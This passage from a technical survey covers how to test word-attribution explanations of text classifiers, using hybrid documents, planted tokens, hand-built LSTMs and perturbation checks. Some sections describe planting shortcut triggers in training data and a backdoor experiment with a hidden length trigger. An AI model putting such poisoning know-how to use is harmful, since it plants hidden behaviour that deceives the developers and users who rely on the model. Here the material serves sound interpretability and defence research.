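| | SHAP | 4.7% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| | L2X | 6.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% |
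| An unselected word ranked above a clearly relevant one | LIME | 24.4% | 32.1% | 13.9% |
| | SHAP | 16.8% | 13.5% | 9.2% |
| | L2X | 28.9% | 31.6% | 29.8% |

In one palate review, the only clearly relevant word was "gorgeous". LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest, and L2X did not rank "gorgeous" among its top 13 words. A human judge might have approved of "mouthfeel" because it is a sensible word for a review of how a beer feels in the mouth.

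The test favours the view behind sufficient subsets, as Camburu and colleagues acknowledge. If the selector would choose "nice" whenever "very good" was missing, then "nice" should have a nonzero Shapley value, possibly a higher one than "very". Some of the scores that the test counts as SHAP's errors may therefore be correct Shapley values. This does not explain L2X's errors, since L2X is designed to select words, and it did worse than SHAP on both measures for every aspect. Camburu and colleagues attribute this to L2X requiring the number of important words in advance.

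They also report that SHAP ranked an average of 9.25 unselected words above a clearly relevant one in the palate reviews, with a standard deviation of 9.70. That average cannot be right. If only 9.2% of the reviews contained any such error, an average of 9.25 would require a standard deviation of at least 29. An average of 0.925 would be consistent with the other two figures.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) later turned the three beer-review networks into ready-made tests for other explanation methods. These tests can reveal failures, but passing them proves little because the role of most selected words remains unknown.

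### Documents made of pieces

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, found a way to test ordinary classifiers. They shuffled sentences from many documents, joined them in groups of ten and had a classifier label each hybrid text. An explanation passed if its top word came from a document that really had the predicted label. They tested five networks on Yelp reviews (positive or negative) and five on newsgroup posts (20 subjects). The table gives the range of pass rates over the five networks:

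| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 91–94% | 83–89% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 84–92% | 79–89% |
| Integrated gradients | 84–90% | 60–89% |
| Leave-one-out, with deletion | 61–87% | 54–82% |
| Gradient length | 61–70% | 25–79% |
| Random word | 66–70% | 19–22% |

LIMSSE, their variant of LIME, runs the classifier on excerpts of one to six consecutive words instead of texts with random gaps. The best version still gave its highest score to a word in the wrong piece for 6% to 9% of the Yelp texts and 11% to 17% of the newsgroup texts. It would also fail on the two-word reader, because the excerpt "was great" puts "great" where that classifier can read it.

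On Yelp, a random word passes about two times out of three, presumably because the predicted label usually matches most of the sentences, so the other methods have to be compared with that rate. Gradient length did no better. On one convolutional network, which keeps only its strongest signals, leave-one-out passed 61% of the time, below the 66% for random scores.

Redundancy may be part of the reason, since such a network can rely on the next strongest phrase when the strongest is removed. Deleting seven neighbouring words at a time raised the pass rate on all five Yelp networks. But Poerner and colleagues computed these scores from the network's raw score for one label, ignoring the other. With gradient times input, switching from the raw score to the probability raised the pass rate on the same network from 86% to 95%, so using the raw score may also be part of the reason.

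The correct answers are only approximate, because a positive review can include a complaint and many sentences are neutral. Poerner and colleagues argue that this doesn't invalidate comparisons between methods, which is reasonable as long as the differences are large. A method also passes whenever its top word is in a suitable sentence, even if the classifier didn't use that word.

Mariotti and colleagues applied the idea to transformers. They joined two or four texts, half of which had the label to be explained, and used only texts that the classifier labelled correctly when given separately. Their measure is the share of the total score that is correctly placed, with positive scores in the texts that have the label and negative scores in the others. It covers all the words, so a method can't do well just by getting one word right by chance.

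Researchers tested DistilBERT classifiers on short film-review excerpts, full IMDB reviews and tweets labelled by emotion. On these datasets, in that order, integrated gradients averaged 0.92, 0.83 and 0.94, and LIME averaged 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85. The other four methods, including DeepLIFT and gradient times input, stayed near the chance level of 0.5. When the researchers built texts by repeating one sentence, integrated gradients ranked its words in much the same order in every copy, so position bias probably had little influence on the method here.

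DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a neutral input, had been one of the best methods in the 2018 test. The networks, the software and the measure all changed between the two studies, so we cannot tell which change caused the different result. A method that did well on an older network may not work on a transformer.

Hybrid texts also don't show whether the classifier used the other pieces. For images, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) removes this doubt by processing each picture in a grid separately and setting the connections from the other pictures to zero, so any credit those pictures receive is certainly wrong. Similarly, text past a classifier's length limit cannot influence the prediction, so any credit it receives is also certainly wrong.

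## How do researchers plant a known answer and see whether an explanation finds it?

Hybrid documents show only roughly which words a classifier should have used. Researchers can establish this more precisely by planting a rule in the training data. If two invented tokens decide the label, and the classifier demonstrably follows them, a faithful explanation should rank those tokens above all others. Tests without a planted answer are easier to pass for the wrong reasons. For example, some researchers check whether an explanation's scores add up to the change in the classifier's output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to have this property pass automatically.

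### Invented tokens in real texts

Bastings and colleagues set out a protocol with six steps:

1. Choose a type of rule that a classifier might learn, such as "this token means label 1".
2. Invent tokens that occur nowhere in the data, such as "#0" and "#1". Insert them at random places in randomly chosen texts, and set each label by the rule, regardless of the text's original label. Add these examples to the real training data, which makes it 20% larger. Build a separate test set in which every text contains the planted tokens.
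3. Train one model on the mixture and a second model of the same design on the real data alone.
4. Run both on the planted test set. The first should be right almost every time and the second only half of the time.
5. Compute word scores for the first model's predictions on this test set.
6. Check whether the planted tokens are at the top of each ranking.

They tried three rules. With the single-token rule, "#0" or "#1" decides the label by itself. With the token-in-context rule, "#0" or "#1" decides the label only if the text also contains a third special token. With the ordered-pair rule, the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and the label is 0 if "#0" comes first and 1 if "#1" does. For the last two rules, they also inserted one of the tokens into some real examples without changing the label, so that no token was informative alone.

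The experiments used BERT and an LSTM that reads text in both directions. The data were film-review sentences from SST-2 (about 20 tokens each), IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. On the planted test sets, every model trained on a mixture was right at least 99.7% of the time, while every model trained on real data alone was right 50% of the time. On ordinary test texts, the planted rules lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would not notice that the model had learned a shortcut.

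### Precision and rank

Let $G(x)$ be the set of $k$ planted tokens in text $x$, and let $\text{top}_r(x)$ be the $r$ tokens with the highest scores. Precision@k is the share of planted tokens among the top $k$, averaged over the test set $D$:

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k}.$$

Mean rank measures how far down the list a reader has to go to find all the planted tokens:

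$$\text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\min\{r : G(x)\subseteq \text{top}_r(x)\}.$$

Suppose the text is "a #0 dull plot #1 throughout", with "#0" and "#1" planted, and the ranking begins "#0", "dull", "plot", "#1". Only one of the top two tokens is planted, so the precision is 0.5. The second planted token comes fourth, so the rank is 4. If another text has both planted tokens at the top, its precision is 1 and its rank is 2. Over the two texts, precision averages 0.75 and rank averages 3.

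A method with higher precision can still have a worse mean rank. For the LSTM on Wikipedia comments with the ordered pair, two ways of turning gradients into scores had precisions of 0.56 and 0.60, but mean ranks of 13 and 21, respectively. The method with the higher precision ranked one planted token near the top and the other far down.

### Results for the ordered pair

The table gives the precision of four methods on the rule that depends on order. Integrated gradients uses a mask token as its baseline for BERT and an "unknown word" token for the LSTM.

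| Method | BERT: SST-2 | BERT: IMDB | BERT: comments | LSTM: SST-2 | LSTM: IMDB | LSTM: comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Gradient × input | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Random scores had a precision of 0.10 on SST-2 and 0.01 on IMDB, so all four methods did better than chance. But the method that worked best for BERT was the worst for the LSTM, while BERT's worst method was the best or tied for best on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, make its gradients less noisy.

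Gradient length does well here, although Kamp and colleagues found that it had the strongest position bias in their test with random labels. The planted tokens are placed at random positions, so a method that always favoured the first token would fail. Apparently, a strong signal in the text overrides the position bias that appears when there is no signal.

An explanation method can have a precision of about 0.7 and still rank some planted tokens poorly. For BERT on IMDB, LIME's precision was 0.71 and its mean rank was 56. If LIME always had at least one planted token in its top two, it missed the other in 58% of the reviews, and the missing token must have ranked about 95th on average in those reviews. That is little better than a random ranking, which would put a single token at about 120th.

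Precision also depends on the type of rule planted. For the LSTM, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 on all three datasets with the single-token rule. On IMDB, it fell to 0.35 with the token-in-context rule, but only to 0.81 with the ordered-pair rule. Testing a method only on single planted words would therefore make it look much better than it is.

Longer texts are generally harder. With 100 samples, LIME's precision for BERT and the ordered pair was 0.71 on SST-2 and 0.44 on IMDB. The IMDB figure rose to 0.70 with 1,000 samples, and by only another 0.01 with 3,000.

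### Small settings with large effects

The method used to reduce a token's gradient to a single score makes a large difference. For BERT on SST-2 with the ordered pair, precision was 1.00 using the gradient's length and 0.42 using the mean of its components. Positive and negative components cancel in the mean, so a token that strongly affects the output can still score near zero.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the mean to search for single tokens planted in SST-2, and found them only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute the poor result to this choice, but that can only be part of the explanation, because the mean found the single token 41% of the time in their own test on the same dataset.

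For integrated gradients, the baseline matters more than the number of steps. With the ordered pair in SST-2, the method's precision for BERT was 0.71 with a mask token as the baseline, 0.31 with the usual zero vector and 0.14 with a padding token. With the zero vector, its precision equalled that of gradient times input in all nine combinations of data and rule, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. This is probably because BERT rescales each token's vector before its first layer, so shrinking the vectors towards zero barely changes what the rest of the network receives, and the extra steps add no information.

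LIME's results depend on how it removes words. For BERT on SST-2 with the token in context, replacing words with an "unknown word" token gave a precision of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for a mask token and 0.63 for deletion. The "unknown word" token appeared during BERT's fine-tuning but the mask token did not, which may be why BERT handled the former better. On IMDB with the ordered pair, however, deletion scored 0.74, slightly above the 0.71 in the table.

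All these figures come from one training run for each model and dataset, so small differences mean little. But they support Bastings and colleagues' narrow recommendation to use gradient length for finding out whether a simple combination of tokens decides BERT's label.

### Finding both tokens is not finding their order

The answer key for the ordered pair is the set {#0, #1}, whichever comes first. A method gets full marks for highlighting both tokens, even if its explanation contains no information about their order. A classifier that reacted to the two tokens in any order would have the same answer key.

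For BERT on SST-2, gradient length had a precision of 0.99 on the token-in-context rule, which ignores word order, and 1.00 on the ordered-pair rule, which depends on it. Both explanations are two highlighted tokens, so they don't show whether order mattered. Gradient length also doesn't show which label a token supports.

A developer might still work out the rule by comparing several texts and their labels, if "#0" and "#1" are highlighted in every text and the label changes with the token that comes first. The scores alone only identify which tokens to look at. The rule would be much harder to find if the tokens were ordinary words. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that a set of word scores "does not reveal the logic of the model" or the interactions between words.

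The accuracy check cannot detect a classifier that uses only the first of the two tokens, because every text in the planted test set for this rule contains both and such a classifier would always be right. The real examples with a single inserted token should discourage this shortcut in training, but the check does not include such texts. If the classifier did use the shortcut, "#1" in "… #0 … #1 …" would count against label 0, because it would point to label 1 if "#0" were missing. LIME would correctly give "#1" a negative score and rank it near the bottom, and the test would count this as an error. Some of the precision values between 0.5 and 1 may therefore reflect what the network learned rather than errors by LIME.

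In about half of the planted examples, the rule agrees with the text's original label, so removing a planted token might change little, as with the ratings in film reviews. This is a smaller problem, because Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the test with examples in which the rule always contradicted the original label.

### Networks with known weights

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) sets every weight in the network by hand, so there is no doubt about what the network does. One task is to decide whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", possibly with other letters in between. The relevant letters are a and b in "acb", but b and c in "bca", which has the same letters in a different order. A method therefore cannot pass by always highlighting the same letters, as it could if the task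 had only one ordered pair.

Hao built two networks for this task. The first counts the letters and the completed pairs. The second simulates an automaton, a machine that moves from one state to another with each letter. Both classify every string correctly, but their explanations look completely different.

For the counting network, most methods gave positive scores to the letters of a completed pair and zero to the rest, though not always. In "aacb", for example, leave-one-out gave both a's a score of zero because either one is enough to complete "ab". For the automaton network, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation usually gave a score only to the last letter.

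To compare the methods, Hao repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter and recomputed the scores until the string contained none of the four pairs. A good explanation should get there quickly. The table shows the average share of the string removed:

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Leave-one-out | 61.8% | 52.6% |
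| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Gradient, components added up | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Integrated gradients was nearly perfect on one network and no better than random on the other. This can happen because the two networks agree only on real strings, and integrated gradients also uses points between a letter's vector and zero, which don't correspond to any string. Leave-one-out had a similar problem because Hao replaced the removed letter with a zero vector, which sends the automaton back to its starting state. Deleting the letter would have produced another valid string, on which the two networks give the same label.

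The lowest-ranked method fails partly because it adds up the gradient's components. In a simpler task, where the network decides whether a string has more a's than b's, the components are equal and opposite, so they sum to zero for every letter. The gradient's length would not be zero, but it would be the same for a and b. Gradient times input and integrated gradients got this task entirely right, with positive scores for a and negative scores for b. Counting suits word scores because each letter makes a fixed contribution, regardless of order.

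Hao's networks differ from trained ones in that many of their values are pushed to their extremes. In the counting network for letter pairs, changing a scaling factor by less than 0.001 visibly altered the integrated-gradients scores. A trained network may be less sensitive. Still, the comparison shows that a method can succeed on one network and fail on another that solves the same task.

### Adding and subtracting

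Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, designed a task in which the answer key depends on order, unlike in the ordered-pair test. An LSTM receives a sequence of numbers, two of which are marked. In one version it has to add the marked numbers, and in the other it has to subtract the second from the first. If the marked numbers are 0.8 and then 0.6, the correct scores for subtraction are 0.8 and −0.6. In the reverse order, they are 0.6 and −0.8.

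Addition can be solved without using order. Subtraction requires the network to remember which number came first. They trained 50 LSTMs on each task and measured how closely the scores followed the two numbers, and what share of the total went to them:

| Task and method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of score on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.8% |
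| Addition: gradient × input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.7% |
| Subtraction: leave-one-out | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25.4% |
| Subtraction: gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98.3% |

For subtraction, the correlation with the second number should be −1. Leave-one-out handled addition perfectly, but for subtraction it gave three-quarters of the total score to numbers that should not have affected the answer.

Arras and colleagues suggest that removing one of the two marked numbers disrupted the network, since every training example contained both. This can't explain the scores of the unmarked numbers, because removing one of those leaves both marked numbers in place. But leave-one-out also replaced each removed number with a zero vector, which never occurred in training, and that alone may have disrupted the network.

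One version of layer-wise relevance propagation also passed both tests. Contextual decomposition, which divides an LSTM's internal state into the contribution of chosen words and the rest, passed only the addition test. Removing the highest-scoring words from real film-review sentences produced quite a different ranking. On a scale where random removal is 0 and leave-one-out is 100, contextual decomposition scored 92 and gradient times input only 66. A method can therefore be good at finding influential words in reviews and still fail when the answer depends on order.

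Subtraction is an easy test for an explanation method, because the networks had a single hidden unit and each number's contribution is simple once its place is known. Arras and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient. According to the follow-up *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), even the successful version of relevance propagation did worse on these tasks when the LSTM had more memory cells.

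### Paired sentences

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Dox and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary language rather than invented tokens or number sequences. It takes 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and writes each in a male and a female version. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt Eleanor" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle Zachary". A classifier has to tell the versions apart, and the words that differ are the ones an explanation should find. In a second dataset, only the words for the grammatical subject change, so "Aunt Eleanor" stays in both versions.

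The measure is the share of the total score that falls on the changed words. Integrated gradients did best on all the BERT models, with LIME close behind. When only the subject changed, most methods stayed below 0.25, and several were hardly better than random scores.

The explanation that did best on the benchmark came from a baseline that never used the classifier. It scored each word by how strongly the word was associated with the label in the data. This was possible because the benchmark tests whether an explanation highlights words related to the label, not whether it highlights words the classifier used. If a BERT model relied on "heart" because of something it had learned in pretraining, a faithful explanation would highlight "heart" and lose points for it.

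Wilming and colleagues intend this, because they want explanations that are true of the data. They attribute part of the low scores to gender bias left over from pretraining. Retraining or fine-tuning BERT's embeddings improved the explanations on the first dataset, although accuracy hardly changed.

The GECOBench paper also acknowledges that its answer key leaves out interactions between words. The two versions of a sentence have the same structure and differ only in their words. The benchmark can therefore show whether a method finds gendered words, but not whether it reveals an effect of word order or length.

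### Tracing a planted name through the network

Real shortcuts are usually weaker than "#0" and "#1", which decide the label almost every time. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and controlled how often each name appeared. One actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 to label two-sentence excerpts.

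When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model correctly classified 84% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54% with the "bad" actor's name in their place. For negative reviews, substituting the "good" actor's name lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review in which the name contradicted the sentiment.

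To locate the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on the same review with the planted name and with a random name. They copied internal values from one run to the other, one component at a time, and recorded how the output changed. The components with the most effect were the fully connected part of the first layer, which processes each token separately, and a few attention heads in the last layers. (Attention heads are units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights.) Copying the values along the path through these components into a run with a random name reproduced a little over half of the accuracy drop on positive reviews. This is direct evidence about the mechanism, although much of the effect passes through other parts of the model.

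They turned the finding into an attribution method called Head-based Token Attribution, or HTA. It selects the heads that most affect the choice between the two labels and gives token $i$ the score

$$\sum_{h} A_{h,i}\, d_{h,i},$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the token from the end of the text, and $d_{h,i}$ is how strongly the information it would copy from there favours one label over the other.

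The test compared the planted name's scores with those of random names in the same reviews. HTA and LIME ranked planted names above random ones about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups, so a developer could more easily choose a threshold without knowing which name was planted. HTA needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. But Eshuijs and colleagues designed HTA after studying how this kind of model processes planted names, so the test favours it.

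HTA also shows which heads to change, whereas an ordinary word score would have identified only the misleading name. Switching off the selected heads reduced the average harm from a misleading name from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with the original names by less than a point.

They conclude that the model decides before it has processed the whole review, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. GPT-2 is a causal transformer, so the vectors at the name's position, and the label information that the heads copy from there, cannot depend on later words. But the heads act at the end of the review, where the model can combine this information with everything else. More than half of the positive reviews kept their correct label despite the "bad" actor.

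The causal design also affects what an HTA score means. In "4/10", HTA gives "10" a higher score than "4" because the model doesn't have the whole rating until it reaches "10". Eshuijs and colleagues warn that information about a whole sentence may collect at its final full stop, which would then get a high score although it contributed nothing itself. HTA shows where the model reads the evidence, which may be later in the text than the words that provided it.

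### Rules about position, length and absence

Researchers have tested order most often. These tests include the ordered pair, Hao's letter pairs and subtraction, and Lu and Datta's tasks with duplicate symbols. One of Lu and Datta's tasks, a duplicate at the start of the sequence, also tests position. The *OrdShap* experiments test position with artificial tokens whose effect grows with their position. Hybrid documents and networks that select the words they use test whether explanations stay within the part of the text that matters.

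Bastings and colleagues deliberately left out position rules because they doubt that a person could recognise even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts. Their protocol could easily include a rule in which "#0" means label 0 in the first half of a text and label 1 in the second half. The answer key would be {#0} in both cases, so a method could reach a precision of 1.00 without showing that position mattered. A better test would require the explanation to change in a predictable way when the token moves, as the signs do in subtraction.

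Missing words are even harder for an explanation to identify. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes a task in which texts in one class always contain the name "John" and texts in the other contain a random word in its place. Deleting the name instead would have made the texts shorter, and the classifier could have used length to identify the class. A classifier can get every text right, but the second class has no word to highlight. Layer-wise relevance propagation spread its scores more evenly over those texts, with the highest averages near the beginning and end of the sentences and around the replaced word.

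Length has the same problem as absence: no particular token is the right answer, so precision@k cannot be calculated. Bastings and colleagues think their protocol extends easily only to rules that a highlight can sensibly display. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a security experiment with a planted length rule, in which integrated gradients gave higher scores to the region around and after the critical length. When a word was planted instead, that word received most of the score. The paper treats this pattern as a qualitative clue and does not measure how reliably it appears. A developer who didn't know the critical length would see a stretch of ordinary words highlighted and probably look for the reason in their meaning.

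## How can a user tell that an explanation has missed something?

Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which words an explanation should highlight, so a developer has to look for signs that it has missed something. If the explanation comes from a surrogate, the easiest sign to check is the surrogate's fit, which the software measures by creating more altered texts and testing how well the surrogate predicts the classifier's output on them.

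### A classifier that reacts to odd and even lengths

TextExplainer, eli5's implementation of LIME, reports two scores for how well the surrogate matches the classifier. One is accuracy, the share of altered texts to which both assign the same label. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the surrogate's probabilities are from the classifier's and is 0 for a perfect match. In both scores, altered texts closer to the original count for more.

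The eli5 tutorial starts with an ordinary classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into four subjects. The classifier gives a post about kidney stones a 0.995 probability of being about medicine. The surrogate fits well, with an accuracy of 0.99 and a divergence of 0.02. As a further check, the tutorial deletes six informative words, including "kidney", "medication" and "pain", and the probability drops to 0.376.

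The tutorial then switches to a deliberately awkward classifier, which assigns a post to medicine if it contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters, and to atheism otherwise. The new explanation correctly identifies "medication" as important but omits length. This time a user could suspect a problem from the fit scores, which are an accuracy of 0.79 and a divergence of 0.33.

A surrogate could come close to an accuracy of 0.79 without learning anything about length. Suppose half of the altered texts contain "medication", and the surrogate gets all of those right. If half of the others have an odd number of characters, predicting the same label for all of them brings the accuracy to 0.75. Word scores can't do much better. Deleting a word with an odd number of letters always switches the length between odd and even, but whether the new length is odd or even depends on which other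 words are missing, so the effects cancel out on average.

The tutorial repairs the explanation by adding two features to the surrogate, one for odd length and one for even length. The accuracy rises to 1.0 and the divergence falls to 0.025. The explanation now lists even length as evidence against medicine, contributing −3.0, while the words contribute a total of +8.6.

The tutorial fits the repaired surrogate to the same post without its last character. This shortened text has an even length, so the full post has an odd one. The classifier therefore had two sufficient reasons to label the full post as medicine, its odd length and the word "medication". Deleting the ten letters of "medication" would leave the length odd and the label unchanged, so the word would have a leave-one-out score of 0 even though it is the only word this classifier looks for.

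The low fit scores showed that the explanation had missed something, but not that the missing factor was length. A developer has to suspect a cause before adding a feature for it, which the tutorial calls "a big if". The feature also has to vary among the altered texts. For example, a token count would be useless if the software masked each word with a single token, because every altered text would have the same count.

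### When a good fit is misleading

A surrogate can fit well even when its explanation has missed something, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a bad one. The tutorial's next classifier uses runs of four or five characters, so parts of words can affect its output. TextExplainer's usual surrogate, which only receives texts with whole words missing, still has an accuracy of 0.92 and a divergence of 0.02. These scores would give the developer little reason to suspect that the classifier uses parts of words.

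Deleting individual characters suits this classifier better, but the accuracy then falls to 0.56 with 5,000 samples and 0.86 with 50,000 because the altered texts are harder to predict. When the tutorial changes at most three characters per sample, the texts are easy to predict and the accuracy is 0.999, but the divergence is 0.71. Almost every sample keeps its label, so the surrogate can get the label right without learning what the probability depends on.

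Even a perfect fit doesn't show whether word order affects the classifier, because the check never includes a reordered text. A developer could test for this by shuffling the words in the test samples and measuring the fit again. A bag-of-words surrogate gives the same output whatever the order, so a clear drop in fit must come from changes in the classifier's output.

Comparing several explanation methods is less useful than it seems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Disagreement is therefore normal, and agreement is only weak evidence that nothing was missed, since methods that only remove words all miss the effects of reordering.

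### Shuffle, move, repeat, pad and cut

The most direct test is to change something that the explanation cannot represent, then run the classifier again. Suppose that a sentiment classifier returns these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| not good, bad | bad, good, not | 0.04 |
| not bad, good | bad, good, not | 0.93 |
| bad, not good | bad, good, not | 0.05 |

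The output changes between the first two rows, although all three rows have the same bag of words. The third row shows that the order of the two verdicts hardly matters, so the output depends mainly on which adjective follows "not".

Different changes test for different effects:

| Change | What stays the same | What a new output suggests | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the words | Words and length | Word order or position matters | The text is now gibberish |
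| Move a sentence | Words, length, order within sentences | Sentence order or position matters | "It" or "but" now refers to the wrong thing |
| Repeat the text | Proportions of the words | Length or word counts matter | The repetition creates new word orders |
| Add neutral padding | The original words and their order | Length or position matters | The padding isn't neutral, or dilutes an average |
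| Cut the end | The beginning | The missing words or the length matter | The last remaining sentence is incomplete |

When shuffling words, it is best to try several random orders and record the probabilities, since a label can stay the same while its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.6. It also helps to check which label the shuffled texts move towards. If texts of every class move towards the same label, the classifier may just be reacting to the scrambling. Pham and colleagues treat labels such as "not duplicate" as a way for a classifier to reject a scrambled sentence, and their grammar classifiers put most scrambled sentences in the "unacceptable" class.

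Smaller changes to word order are easier to interpret. When Pham and colleagues kept groups of three neighbouring words together, the share of film reviews that kept their correct label rose from 84% to 91%. When they swapped only two nouns, 98% of the reviews kept their correct label, compared with 72% of the examples in the grammar task. They consider the swap a harder test because it often changes the meaning while leaving the syntax intact. But swapping two nouns in a film review seldom turns praise into criticism, so an unchanged label is often correct. A swap that should change the label, such as turning "not bad, good" into "not good, bad", is more informative.

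In languages whose word endings show who did what to whom, a classifier may not need word order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) therefore tests two multilingual models in five languages by combining reordering with reducing words to their dictionary forms. If the output changes only when both word order and endings are removed, the endings were probably making up for the lost order.

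Moving a sentence is a milder test than shuffling words because each sentence stays readable. Trying the sentence in every position shows whether the classifier favours the beginning or the end. If moving any sentence has much the same effect, the order of the sentences may matter more than the position of any one of them.

Repeating a text changes neither the average of its embeddings nor SLALOM's prediction, so if the classifier's output changes, neither can fully explain that output. The added length is only one possible reason for the change. Classifier A, which requires "a" before "b", returns 0 for "b a" but 1 for "b a b a", because the repetition puts the first "a" before the second "b". Repeating a long text can also push the second copy past the classifier's input limit.

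Padding the text with a neutral sentence can separate the effect of length from that of position. Adding the sentence at the end makes the text longer without moving the original words, while adding it at the start also moves every word. If only padding at the start changes the output, position is the more likely reason. The developer should try several sentences, because one that seems neutral to a person may not be neutral to the classifier.

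*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a similar test for written explanations, which inserts random adjectives before nouns. If the prediction changes, the new explanation should mention the added word. If the prediction stays the same, the test is inconclusive. The same reasoning applies to word scores. If padding changes the label but the new explanation gives the padding no weight, the explanation has missed the padding's effect.

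An unchanged output is only weak evidence that length has no effect. Adding a character to the kidney-stone post makes its length even, but the awkward classifier still returns medicine because the post contains "medication". To see the effect of length, the developer would have to delete that word first. Adding one character would then change the label to atheism.

For the last test, the developer can cut the text from the end, one sentence at a time. If cutting the second half makes no difference, the classifier may never have received it, a rating in the first half may have overridden it, or it may have been redundant. Replacing the second half with text of the opposite sentiment helps distinguish these cases. If the probability stays the same to the last decimal place with several replacements, the software probably cuts the text off before that point. If the probability changes slightly,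 the classifier uses the ending but gives it little weight. Running the original second half alone then shows whether it is enough to produce the label.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two standard measures test the highlighted words themselves. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define them as

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j .$$

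Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability of the predicted label for the full text, $r$ is the set of highlighted words, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without them. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should lower the probability. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the important words alone should be enough to preserve it. (The prose in Kamp and colleagues' paper swaps the two descriptions, although their formulas are correct.)

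In the first toy example of "not good", the probability of "negative" was 0.9 for the full text, 0.6 for "not" and 0.1 for "good". Highlighting "not" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Highlighting "good" swaps the two values, so "not" scores better on both measures.

For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. They report the same figures for random scores, to show how much an explanation adds. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, against 0.06 for random scores. On much shorter sentence pairs, it had 0.44, against 0.08. Explanations based on attention weights did worse than random scores on one measure for the sentence pairs, sufficiency (0.58 against 0.49).

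An explanation can score perfectly and still leave out word order. If it highlights both words in "a b", the comprehensiveness is 1 and the sufficiency is 0, whether the classifier needs "a" before "b" or accepts either order. If a classifier instead requires at least ten words, removing any half of a twelve-word text reduces the output from 1 to 0, so a random explanation does as well as any other. High comprehensiveness that is no better than a random explanation's is therefore a reason to test for length.

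The two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, also fail when the classifier has learned nothing. Kamp and colleagues calculated them for the punctuation-mark texts with random labels. For BERT, the plain gradient was by far the most position-biased method, but it scored 0.00 on both measures. The other five methods scored between −0.03 and 0.01, so the scores did not distinguish the plain gradient from the rest. Removing words could hardly affect a prediction that was little more than a guess. Kamp and colleagues suggest using scores near zero as a check on the classifier instead.

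Good scores can also be misleading. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raises the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations on one task from 0.13 to 0.61 without changing the classifier's performance. Its method detects texts with words removed and changes the output only for those. The same method raises the score of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, higher than the 0.61 of the attention-based ones.

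### The objection from unnatural texts

Almost all these checks run the classifier on texts unlike those in its training data. Rychener and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary classifier that judges every natural text correctly but reverses its answer if there is no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" changes the output, so "was" looks important. They argue that this apparent importance doesn't reflect how the classifier handles natural text. The example is slightly flawed, because people do write reviews without verbs, such as "Great food!", and a developer would want to know that the classifier gets those wrong.

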